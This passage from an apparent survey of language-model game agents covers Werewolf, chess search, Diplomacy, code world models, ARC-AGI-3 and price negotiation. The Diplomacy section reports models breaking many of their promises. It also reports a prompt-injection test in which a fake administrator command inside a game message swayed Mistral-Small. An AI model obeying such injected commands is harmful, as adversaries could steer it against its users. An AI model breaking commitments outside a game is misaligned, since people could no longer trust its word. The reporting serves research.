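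In step 4, the researchers use direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely. They use the solver's regrets to decide which speech is better. The paper says the speech with lower regret is preferred, but under its own formula a high regret marks an action that would have done well, so this is probably a slip or a different sign convention.

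The speeches became more strategic. In one of the three groups of Werewolf speeches from the first cycle, players gave away that they were Werewolves. This group later disappeared, and new ones formed in which a Werewolf posed as the Seer with invented findings or defended its teammate by casting suspicion on others. Against the final version of the agent, the version from the first cycle won 54% of games as the Werewolves, the second 63% and the third 73%.

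Xu, Gu and colleagues also pitted other agents against their final version, with 100 games for each side:

| Agent | Wins as Werewolves | Wins as villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model (ReAct) | 58% | 16% |
| Cicero-like agent | 66% | 21% |
| Fixed language model with a learned choice of speech | 69% | 25% |
| Latent-space policy optimisation | 73% | 27% |

The Cicero-like agent chose from 13 actions that the researchers had defined by hand, such as claiming to be the Seer. The new method doesn't use such a list, but its margin of error is plus or minus 11 points, so these results don't show that it is stronger than the Cicero-like agent or the agent with a fixed language model. Every opponent was a program, and the solver has no penalty for departing from human play, so it may find bluffs that work on other language models but fail with people.

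### Guiding a tree search

A prior can also make a deeper search practical. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to take a board position as text and output the legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning. In their "external planning", a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and queries the model at every new position.

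The program turns the estimates into a prior by favouring the best *k* moves and leaving a little probability for all the rest:

$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\exp(Q(a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a' \in \text{top } k} \exp(Q(a')/\tau)} + \frac{\varepsilon}{L}$$

Here *L* is the number of legal moves, and τ is a temperature, not an anchor policy. The first term is zero for moves outside the top *k*. Schultz and colleagues used *k* = 5, ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, although they adjusted the temperature during the game. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and the best five have winning chances of 60%, 55%, 50%, 40% and 30%. Their prior probabilities are about 44%, 27%, 16%, 6% and 2%, and each of the other 25 moves gets 0.17%. The search can still reach a move that the model scores too low, whereas piKL can never choose a move that has zero probability under its anchor policy.

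At each position the search follows the move with the highest value of

$$\bar{V}(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $\bar{V}(a)$ is the average result of the lines that began with *a*, *N*(*a*) is the number of those lines, *N* is the total for all moves, and *c* is a constant. An unexplored move's score depends on its prior. As the search returns to the move, the second term shrinks and its average result counts for more.

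The model also replaces the program that normally applies the rules, by predicting the board after each move. Its predictions were correct 99.6% of the time even on randomly generated chess positions unlike any in normal play. If its output breaks the required format, the search abandons that line.

| Chess agent | Estimated Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 2923 | – |
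| With 100 simulations | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| With 500 simulations | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3209 | 729 seconds |

Schultz and colleagues estimated these ratings from games that included versions of the chess engine Stockfish with known ratings in fast chess. Their agent would be far too slow for fast chess, so the ratings are better evidence of how much search improves the agent than of how strong it is relative to other players.

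### Writing the search out as text

In internal planning, the model does the search itself. Schultz and colleagues generated search trees up to three moves deep and trained the model to produce such trees as text. Given a position and a search size, the model lists promising moves, follows each one to the opponent's best replies, and carries the values back to the starting position, all in a single output. In one example, it first chose a move to d6, but after searching one step further it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Its trees had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and it played better with a larger tree.

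Neither kind of planning shows that general text can replace game records, because the model trained only on games. It has the architecture of a language model but started from random weights. Its training data for standard chess included about 58.7 million games that people had played on the site Lichess. Stockfish supplied the value of each move, so the prior favours winning moves, whether or not a person would play them. The model can't converse, because it never trained on ordinary language.

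### Choosing orders one unit at a time

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a general language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for no-press Diplomacy. It chooses orders one unit at a time to avoid comparing whole sets of orders. Its prompt describes the board, the previous turn, the orders already chosen and the candidate orders for the next unit. DipNet also works unit by unit, but it learned from orders that people gave, while DipLLM learns to reproduce the policy of a piKL planner.

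The planner gives each complete set of orders a weight

$$W(a_1,\dots,a_D) = \exp\big(Q(a_1,\dots,a_D) + \beta \log \tau(a_1,\dots,a_D)\big)$$

where *D* is the number of units, τ is the anchor policy and β sets its influence. The target for unit *d* adds up the weights of all the ways to complete the turn:

$$\pi^*(a_d \mid a_1,\dots,a_{d-1}) = \frac{\sum_{a_{d+1},\dots,a_D} W(a_1,\dots,a_D)}{\sum_{a_d,\dots,a_D} W(a_1,\dots,a_D)}$$

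Suppose France has two armies, and the four possible sets of orders have these weights:

| | Marseilles supports Burgundy | Marseilles moves to Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Paris moves to Burgundy | 6 | 1 |
| Paris moves to Picardy | 1 | 2 |

The weights add up to 10, so the army in Paris should go to Burgundy with probability 7/10. If it does, the army in Marseilles should support it with probability 6/7. Multiplying the two gives 6/10, the share that the planner gave to that pair of orders. Xu, Chai and colleagues prove that this always holds, so in principle choosing orders one unit at a time gives the same probabilities as choosing them together. In practice the sums have too many terms to compute, so the researchers replace each sum with the weight of a single complete set of orders that the planner sampled.

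They then tested how much each part of the design contributed, with one agent playing against six copies of DipNet:

| Chooses unit by unit | Trained on planner's targets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2% |
| No | Yes | 0.8% |
| Yes | No | 9.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 29.4% |

An agent as strong as DipNet would score 14.3%. Llama's general knowledge therefore helped somewhat once the model could consider one unit at a time, but the model still played worse than DipNet, which imitates people. But it learned quickly. After training on 100 games, it had overtaken a copy of DipNet trained on the same games, and after 500 it was 6.7 points ahead.

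The training method also mattered. Direct preference optimisation, which had worked in Werewolf, produced an agent that scored only 1.2%. Xu, Chai and colleagues had used rewards to label the better of two sets of orders, and they attribute the low score to the difficulty of making that comparison when the results depend on many units and later turns.

### DipLLM against Cicero

In a pool of five agents that all played without search, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero's no-press policy scored 20.8%. DNVI, DORA and DipNet each scored below 7%. DipLLM's lead over Cicero's policy is small but well outside the standard errors, which are at most 0.3 points. However, the comparison leaves out the planner that Cicero normally uses to choose its orders.

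Xu, Chai and colleagues also tested DipLLM without search against six copies of Cicero that used search. DipLLM won more than one game in seven, the average for seven players, at every search setting they tried, and it needed only 10% to 20% of Cicero's time per turn. In a small further test, adding search to DipLLM raised its score from 16.7% to 20.2%. The opponents in that test are listed as DipNet in the paper's text but as Cicero in its table. Cicero seems more likely, since DipLLM without search had scored 29.4% against DipNet.

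DipLLM is best known for beating Cicero with 1.5% of the training data. Xu, Chai and colleagues estimated that figure from graphics processor use because the papers on Cicero and earlier agents don't give exact amounts of data. It is therefore closer to a comparison of computation than a count of games. The figure refers to the data for DipLLM's final training, which DipNet generated by playing. DipNet had learned from human games, and it served as the anchor for the planner that set DipLLM's targets. DipLLM's human conventions could therefore have come from the human games DipNet learned from as easily as from Llama's general training.

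No people played against DipLLM, and none of the tests involved dialogue. The tests show that a language model can learn a planner's policy with little training and then play well without the planner, but they don't show that it can negotiate as Cicero does.

### Where the conventions come from

The priors in these designs do different jobs, and only some of them carry human conventions.

| Design | What the model supplies | Where the conventions come from |
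|---|---|---|
| instructRL | A small bonus for some actions | A person's written instruction |
| Latent-space policy optimisation | Candidate speeches | The language model, then self-play |
| External planning | Move values and a short list | Stockfish's evaluations |
| DipLLM | A starting policy that learns quickly | A planner anchored to human games |

Each design also needs something made for the particular game, such as an engine's evaluations or a planner's targets. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that broad pretraining gives agents more ways to interact with games but doesn't remove the need for game-specific structure. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) gives another example from Hanabi, where a language model helped a Q-learning agent learn faster, but only after training on expert play.

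Language models pick up some human conventions from text, but two models may not apply the same ones. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small game of Hanabi in which Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to get GPT 5.2 to play a red 1. The hint also pointed to an older card, a yellow 1 that was no longer useful. Gemini's plan relied on its partner playing the newly identified card. GPT 5.2 followed a principle common among human players, that partners hint only at cards worth playing, and also treated the older card as the one to play first. It played the yellow 1 and lost the team's only life. Both readings of the hint were sensible, and a prior taken from either model would have carried that model's assumptions into the agent.

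A small amount of human data, as in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, could show which reading a particular group of players uses. No one has directly compared any of the four designs above with an anchor learned from such data, so it is unclear whether a language model is a better source of conventions than a few hundred recorded games.

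## The case for having language models write games and strategies as code

An agent can use a language model once to write a program that implements the rules of the game, and a planner can then search over that program on every turn. Supporters of this approach point out that language models write code well but often make illegal moves and look ahead poorly when they play. Developers can also test the program before the first game. If the program is correct, more computing time makes the planner stronger without further calls to the language model.

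Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) call such a program a code world model in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. It describes what each move does, whereas the priors in instructRL and DipLLM describe which moves to prefer.

### From written rules to a working program

Faced with a new game, Lehrach and colleagues' agent first plays five games at random. It records every position, the legal moves, what each player could see and the rewards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, receives these records along with a written description of the rules. It then writes Python functions that

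- list the legal moves in a position,
- work out the position that follows a move,
- determine what each player can observe,
- give the probabilities of chance events, such as dice rolls, and
- detect the end of the game and award the scores.

The tests come from the recorded games. Suppose a game of Connect Four, where players drop discs into seven columns, began with a disc in the fourth column. The tests check that the program puts the disc at the bottom of that column, passes the turn to the other player and still lists all seven columns as legal moves. If the program leaves the disc at the top, a test fails, and the language model receives the error message and writes a corrected version.

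The agent repairs its code until every test passes or it has called the language model 500 times. It keeps several drafts, so it can return to an earlier one when later repairs fail, and it usually repairs a draft that passes many tests or has had few repairs so far. Connect Four took two calls on average, a new variant of chess about five, and backgammon about 17. In the five games without hidden information, the finished programs correctly predicted at least 99.9% of moves in unseen games.

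The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search with 1,000 simulations per move. To value a new position, it either plays ten random games from there or uses a value function that the language model also wrote as code. The recorded games don't show the true value of a position, so the agent generates several value functions and chooses among them with a tournament inside its own program. The value functions improved play in only two of the ten games tested.

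### Inferring hidden cards

In a card game, the planner also needs to know which cards the opponent might hold, so Lehrach and colleagues have the language model write an inference function. The function takes everything a player has seen and done and returns a complete game history that could explain it, including the hidden deals. They test the function by replaying this history in the code world model, and it passes if the player would have seen and done exactly the same things. The planner samples many such histories and searches from the positions they lead to.

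These tests rule out impossible cards, but they don't check whether the function returns the possible ones in the right proportions. In a game with one jack, one queen and one king, if a player holds the king and the opponent bets, the opponent could have either the jack or the queen. A function that always returns the queen would therefore pass every test. If this opponent usually bets with the jack as a bluff, the planner would prepare for the wrong hand.

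The tests of the rules normally use records that reveal the hidden cards after the game. Lehrach and colleagues also studied a harder case, which they call "closed deck", where the agent never sees those cards. They dropped every test that needs hidden information and kept the replay test and a check that random games run without errors. The language model has to write rules and an inference function that fit together.

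A successful replay still provides some evidence about the rules. If *o* is what the player observed and $\tilde h$ is a history that reproduces it, the probability that the program *M* gives to the observations is

$$p_M(o) = \sum_h p_M(o \mid h)\,p_M(h) \;\ge\; p_M(\tilde h)$$

The inequality holds because $p_M(o \mid \tilde h)$ is 1. In the three-card game, the player sees a king with probability 1/3. One deal that produces this observation, with the king going to the player and the queen to the opponent, has probability 1/6, so finding it shows that the program gives the observation a probability of at least 1/6. If a program's rules made the observation impossible, no such history would exist and the program would fail.

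### Ten games against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Lehrach and colleagues tested the agent on ten two-player games, including four new ones that the language model couldn't have seen in training. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the same rules and recorded games but chose its moves directly. The agent did as well or better in nine of the ten games. This table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 200 matches of each. A player forfeited by making an illegal move or failing to give a valid one.

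| Game | Agent's wins | Losses | Draws | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 68 | 118 | 14 | 16 |

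The other three games were bargaining, gin rummy and Leduc poker, a small poker game with six cards. The agent scored higher than Gemini in bargaining and gin rummy. Its average score was also slightly higher in Leduc poker, but the results there varied widely.

Players had to work out for themselves which moves were legal, and the agent's program did this much better than Gemini. All 200 backgammon wins and nearly all the chess wins came from forfeits, so they are weak evidence of good strategy. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe give better evidence of planning, because Gemini almost always played legally in those games and still lost.

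Lehrach and colleagues also played the agent against a planner that had the true rules. They describe the two as similarly strong in all the games without hidden information, but in their detailed results the agent lost 92% to 93% of its backgammon games. The reason isn't clear, since its backgammon programs had been almost perfectly accurate in tests.

Gin rummy was the clearest failure. After 500 calls, the program still passed only 84% of the tests from the recorded games and 79% from new games according to the paper's text, or 78% and 75% according to its table. The inference function was right only about half the time. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that the language model struggled with the scoring, which has several stages and special cases. The agent forfeited 94% of its games against the planner with the true rules, and on average it lost slightly to random play. It beat Gemini only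 because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the time.

When the hidden cards were never revealed, the inference functions became less accurate, and the agent lost to Gemini at gin rummy when it played second. In Hand of War, however, it now won more games than it lost. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that it improved because the language model was free to write a simpler program. The forfeits are consistent with this explanation, since 50 of the agent's 118 losses in the original test were forfeits and it forfeited no games in the new one.

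### Later models and smaller ones

Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model, and the comparisons with later models use small ones. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5-nano write programs for well-known games, then tested a planner using each program against the same model choosing moves directly. In Connect Four, one planner won 29 of 30 games and the other won all 30, although the models made only two illegal moves in total. In tic-tac-toe, the planners won 39 of 60 games and lost three. Each pairing of program and opponent cost less than 14 cents to run.

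The models did much better at translating written rules into code than at discovering the rules themselves. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a program that passed the tests for a new chess-like game in four of five attempts. It never succeeded when Aguilar Martín withheld the written rules and supplied only recorded games. Even when a model is given the rules, its program can pass the tests while omitting a rule that rarely applies.

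Giving a small model a list of the legal moves doesn't make it a good player either. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), cheap language models chose from the legal moves in a new strategy game and lost to random play. A plain search program won 91% of its games against one simple hand-written bot and 95% against another. None of these experiments shows how a code world model would fare against the strongest language models of late 2026.

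Other researchers have tried to make the programs cheaper to write. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to produce a code world model in one attempt, without repairs. It first learned to imitate correct programs for 23 games. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for programs that passed four kinds of check:

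1. The code compiles and contains the required functions.
2. Random games run without crashes or contradictions.
3. The program agrees with short example games that a larger model wrote from the rules.
4. In games with hidden information, the inferred history reproduces what the player saw.

On seven other games, the average score on these checks rose from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Most of the points came from the easier checks. The small model's agreement with the example games rose from 8.5% to 14.4%, and its score on hidden information rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. In several programs, it left a comment that the inference function was too difficult and wrote a simplified one. Serapio and colleagues didn't test the programs with planners, but a planner could hardly rely on rules that fail on most of the example games.

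### Writing the planner as well

A language model can also write the search algorithm. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly edits two kinds of program and keeps the successful versions. One is a general search procedure for all games. The other estimates, for a single game, which moves look promising, how good a position is, and what the hidden cards might be.

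A weak search procedure can look strong if it is paired with good knowledge of the game. To separate the two, Li and colleagues compare each new procedure *m* with a standard one, using the same knowledge for both:

$$\text{Amplification} = \frac{F(m) - F(m_{\text{ref}})}{U_{\max} - F(m_{\text{ref}})}$$

*F* is the average score and $U_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. If the standard procedure averages 0.2, the new one averages 0.6 and the maximum is 1, the new procedure closes half of the gap between the standard procedure's average and the maximum.

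Li and colleagues tested the new search procedures on more than 400 games, including 360 that a program had generated from written rules. The procedures ranked above the standard one in 70% of the generated games and in 62% of 19 existing games not used in their development. But specialised engines for games such as chess and Go won nearly every game at medium and high settings. Better search used the available knowledge well but didn't make up for what was missing.

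A deceptive opponent can also exploit the inference functions, because they guess its hidden cards from its actions. Li and colleagues measured how much each agent would lose to an ideal opponent, and found that adding the new inference function raised this loss from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice.

### Code that checks or chooses the moves

Other designs skip the world model and use code for the agent's decisions. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) began with a program that only checks moves. The language model proposes moves until the program accepts one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these checkers itself and repaired them whenever they misclassified a move. The checkers eliminated illegal moves in test runs of 145 text-based games.

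With code that checks whether its moves are legal, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%, across 16 two-player games. In an earlier chess competition, where Flash had no such checker, illegal moves caused 78% of its losses. Much of the benefit of code in these games may therefore come from enforcing the rules, which doesn't require a planner.

Lou and colleagues also had the model write programs that choose every move in 16 one-player games. The programs' average reward was 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. GPT-5.2 did better in five games, the programs in three, and they tied in the other eight. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640. Lou and colleagues didn't try this with two-player games, because playing those well often requires searching through the opponent's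 replies, and the language model would also have to write a world model for the search.

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with opponents by keeping a pool of successful programs. The language model starts each new program from the three highest-rated ones. The draft plays opponents from the pool, and the model then reviews the match records, lists the faults it finds and revises the code. Drafts stay in a temporary pool until one wins more than 60% of its matches and joins the main pool.

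Lv and colleagues tested this on a wrestling game where the goal is to push the opponent's disc out of a ring. After 20 rounds of improvement, the program won every match against a random player and against programs written using three simpler prompting methods. These are weak opponents, and the experiment didn't include an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Writing best responses in self-play

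*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this idea that is closer to game theory. Its method, CSRO, also keeps a population of programs. In each round, it plays them against one another and calculates an equilibrium σ, which is a mixture of the existing programs. It then asks a language model for a program that does as well as possible against that mixture:

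$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \sigma}\big[u(\pi, \pi')\big]$$

Here *u* is the average payoff. The new program joins the population, and the process repeats. An existing method, policy-space response oracles, does the same thing but trains a neural network in each round.

Suppose the game is 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, and the population contains one program that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. The equilibrium is to pick one of the three at random, with equal probability, and use it for the whole game. No fixed move beats this mixture, but a program can watch the opponent's first throw and win the remaining 999. The language model can therefore beat the mixture by writing programs that adapt.

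Hennes and colleagues tried several ways of obtaining each new program. The model could write it in one attempt, revise it when it was losing, or improve it through AlphaEvolve, a system that generates many variants and builds on the best. They tested the final mixtures against 43 bots, most of them from past programming competitions. In this table, a score is wins minus losses over 1,000 throws:

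| Agent | Average score | Loss to the most difficult bot |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO with revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| CSRO, one attempt, no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| Neural networks in place of programs | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Language model choosing every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| Regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 |

The programs did far better than the neural networks, and information about the opponents made the programs much harder to exploit. But regret minimisation, an older self-play method, had a higher average and a smaller worst loss than either main CSRO version. The language model that chose every throw also had a higher average, although it needed 1,000 calls per game.

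In repeated Leduc poker, CSRO with AlphaEvolve averaged 49.3 against three opponents, compared with 39.8 for an equilibrium strategy. It lost only 4.4 to the equilibrium player and made up for this by exploiting the other two opponents, one that always called and one that folded whenever it could. The best program estimated how often its opponent folded and used this estimate to decide when to bluff.

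In late 2025, expert programmers could still write much better strategies than language models could. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight language models revised their programs between rounds of competition in six games. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't win a single round against a bot written by a human expert. It also adapted poorly, winning 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Newer models may have narrowed the gap with expert programmers.

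### Readable strategies and human habits

Code would help human partners mainly because they can read it. People in Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi experiment did much better with an agent after reading a short description of its convention. A program could provide such a description for any strategy, and a developer could change a rule that confuses people. But readable code can still be complicated. The best rock-paper-scissors program that Hennes and colleagues found combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent, and few players could anticipate its next throw. None of these studies tested its programs with human partners.

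A code world model has a more basic limitation, because the rules of a game don't include its conventions. A perfect program for the two drivers on a narrow road wouldn't show which side people use. Planners for Diplomacy already had a correct program for the rules but still needed records of human games to predict the other players. Negotiation would be even harder to model, and Lou and colleagues left out the games in their collection that depend on free conversation.

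Code can represent human habits if it is fitted to human play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used 129,087 choices that 411 people made playing rock-paper-scissors against bots. AlphaEvolve wrote programs to predict a player's next throw, selecting for both accuracy and simplicity. The resulting programs predicted human play better than standard models from behavioural economics.

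Wang and colleagues did the same for language models playing against the same bots. The simple program that best described people's play learned the value of each throw from experience and kept a basic model of the opponent. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro's play modeled the opponent in more detail and also learned from throws it could have made but didn't. The strongest language models won more often than people. At least in this game, a language model's own play would be a poor guide to what people do.

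Such a program gives a probability for each move, so it could serve as a readable anchor policy for a planner like piKL, while a code world model supplied the rules. No one has tested this combination. It would still depend on records of human play, and fitting these programs to a game with only three moves took more than 100,000 human choices.

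## The case for a language model without a separate planner

Someone still has to build and test a planner that searches over code. In games that depend on other people, they also have to give it a way to predict those people. A simpler design is to describe the position in words to a general language model and play the move it chooses.

A general language model's training text covers many games, as well as people bargaining, keeping promises and taking revenge. If a rule changes or an ally does something odd, the model can reason about the new situation even if no recorded game contains anything similar. Cicero's networks learned one game on one map. To play another negotiation game, Meta would have had to retrain the anchor policy, the value function, the message model and the filters, while a general model needs little more than a new prompt. General models also improve with each release,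 without any work by the people who use them to play games.

The main objection is that a language model without a separate planner chooses worse moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, lost most of its contests with planners that searched over code it had written. But that model dates from 2025, and a model's play also depends on the prompt.

### Turning the Diplomacy board into text

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues built a harness for full-press Diplomacy, the software that connects a language model to the game. For each territory the player holds, the harness lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres to capture, with the shortest route to each. The entry for an Italian army in Venice lists the Austrian fleet in neighbouring Trieste and gives a route to the Austrian army in Vienna through Tyrolia and Bohemia. The prompt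 also includes recent orders, the player's goals and private diary, and a rating of every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

After each round of messages, the model writes a summary of what the players agreed, which orders it plans to give, and whether it plans to keep those agreements. The summary has to be complete, because the model isn't given the full conversation again when it chooses its orders. The summary plays a similar role to Cicero's intent, but Cicero has a plan before it writes a message. This model negotiates first, and no separate calculation checks whether the deal is worth making. The harness computes routes and legal moves, but it doesn't predict the other players' orders or compare the results of different moves.

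### Twenty games as France

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Every turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games ended by 1925. The score was

$$Y_{\text{alive}} + C + W\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

Here $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year France was eliminated, or the last year if it survived, and *C* is its number of supply centres at that point. *W* is 1 if France won and 0 otherwise, so the last term rewards an early win. The published scores are consistent with counting years from 1900. France would then score 37 if it survived to 1925 with 12 centres, and 53 if it won with 18 centres in 1915.

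OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2 40.6 and the much smaller Mistral-Small 31.1. Larger models generally did better, but the margins of error for the top two were more than 3 points, so their order means little. In games without messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was clearer, at 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that when messages were allowed, good relations with its neighbours made o3 reluctant to take their territory.

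Between 6% and 14% of the orders were invalid, depending on the model, even though the prompt listed legal moves. The list covered a player's own moves and the support its units could give each other, but not support for other powers' units. The model had to work out those orders itself, and alliances depend on them. Planners such as Cicero's avoid invalid orders because they choose only among legal ones.

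### Rewriting the prompt

The models also played too passively. With the original prompt, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders told a unit to hold its position. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive versions:

| Main advice in the prompt | Mistral-Small's orders to hold |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 58.9% |
| Support your own attacks first, then your allies' | 45.8% |
| Nearly every hold wastes a turn | 40.8% |
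| Holding never wins, so plan to capture a centre | 24.1% |

With the last version, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten, and captured nearly twice as many centres. Ten games is a small sample, but chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time.

The models could evidently play better than they did with the first prompt. However, they improved because someone who understood Diplomacy had written strategic advice for them, so the general model wasn't quite ready to play a new game on its own. Writing a page of advice still takes far less work than collecting tens of thousands of human games.

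The advice may also have suited the opponents, which were language models too. Smaller models often ordered more than half their units to hold, and an aggressive France should do well against such passive neighbours. People would be more likely to band together against it. No people played in these games, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how a current model would do against people.

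### Broken promises and false commands

An ally also has to keep its promises. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in four models' messages and check them against the orders that followed, over eight games per model. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another unit, but 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

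Some of these failures may not have been deliberate. The count includes promises that a model meant to keep but failed to carry out, and a promise of support, unlike a promise to stay neutral, requires a correctly written order. The ally loses the battle whether or not the failure was deliberate. Cicero reduces this problem by writing messages about orders that it already plans to give.

Kimi-K2 also accepted some very bad deals. In one game, it played Turkey and o3 played Russia. o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have defended the city. Russia took it and moved on to Ankara, and Turkey was soon eliminated. A planner with a reasonable value function would have rated Turkey's position as worse after giving up a home supply centre.

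A language model can also treat an opponent's message as an instruction. In another experiment, one player inserted a fake administrator's command into its messages and told the recipients to obey it. The recipients were copies of Mistral-Small that regarded the sender as an enemy, and their attitude toward it improved in 31% of attempts. Other models may resist this better. Cicero's planner doesn't follow instructions in messages, although Cicero can be misled about what a player will do, as Russia's false thanks for a convoy showed.

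### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Evidence from 2026 gives a very different picture of how models handle new rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then reach it. The score rewards solving a level in few actions, so trying actions at random scores poorly. People can solve all the games.

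When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from that spring, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, then a record, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

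ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Neither harness supplies the rules or a planner.

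GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness. Keeping its earlier work seems to have helped more than thinking longer about each move. OpenAI had already complained in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the generic harness understated its models' performance.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to reach its score.

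The models also learn the games quickly. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public, had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

Part of the early difficulty may have been reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games, written to keep as much of the original logic as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. But some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions may simply have been easier.

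These scores are strong evidence that a general model can learn unfamiliar rules without a separate planner. They don't measure how well it works with partners, because the games have no other players. Some games contain guards or moving patrols, but these follow fixed rules. The same action in the same position always has the same result, so the model can learn how a game works by experimenting. But a human ally may react differently to the same action the second time, and may stop cooperating after a careless experiment.

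### Training a model to bargain

A developer can also train the language model itself on games, so that it learns from results as well as from text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for haggling over prices. A buyer with a secret budget *B* negotiates with a seller that has a secret minimum price *C*. If they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

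$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

Suppose the budget is $50 and the seller can't go below $30. A deal at $35 gives the buyer a reward of 15/20, or 0.75. Failed talks give a reward of zero, and offering more than the budget brings a one-point penalty. If the seller's minimum is above the budget, any deal has a negative reward, so the buyer learns to walk away.

Both sides were copies of Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, but only the buyer learned. Training grouped the buyer's negotiation attempts and reinforced those that scored better than the rest of their group. Software stopped the seller from agreeing to a price below its minimum, so that the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's mistakes.

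At first the buyer opened close to its full budget. It soon learned to open very low, and by the twentieth round of training many sellers were walking away. It then raised its opening offers until deals became common again. By the sixtieth round, it again opened low but kept the seller talking longer, and about 90% of the possible deals went through.

Liu and colleagues tested it on 128 products that it hadn't seen in training:

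| Buyer | Average reward | Deals reached | Share of the possible saving, when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 after training | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen3 before training | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.34 | 91% | 37% |

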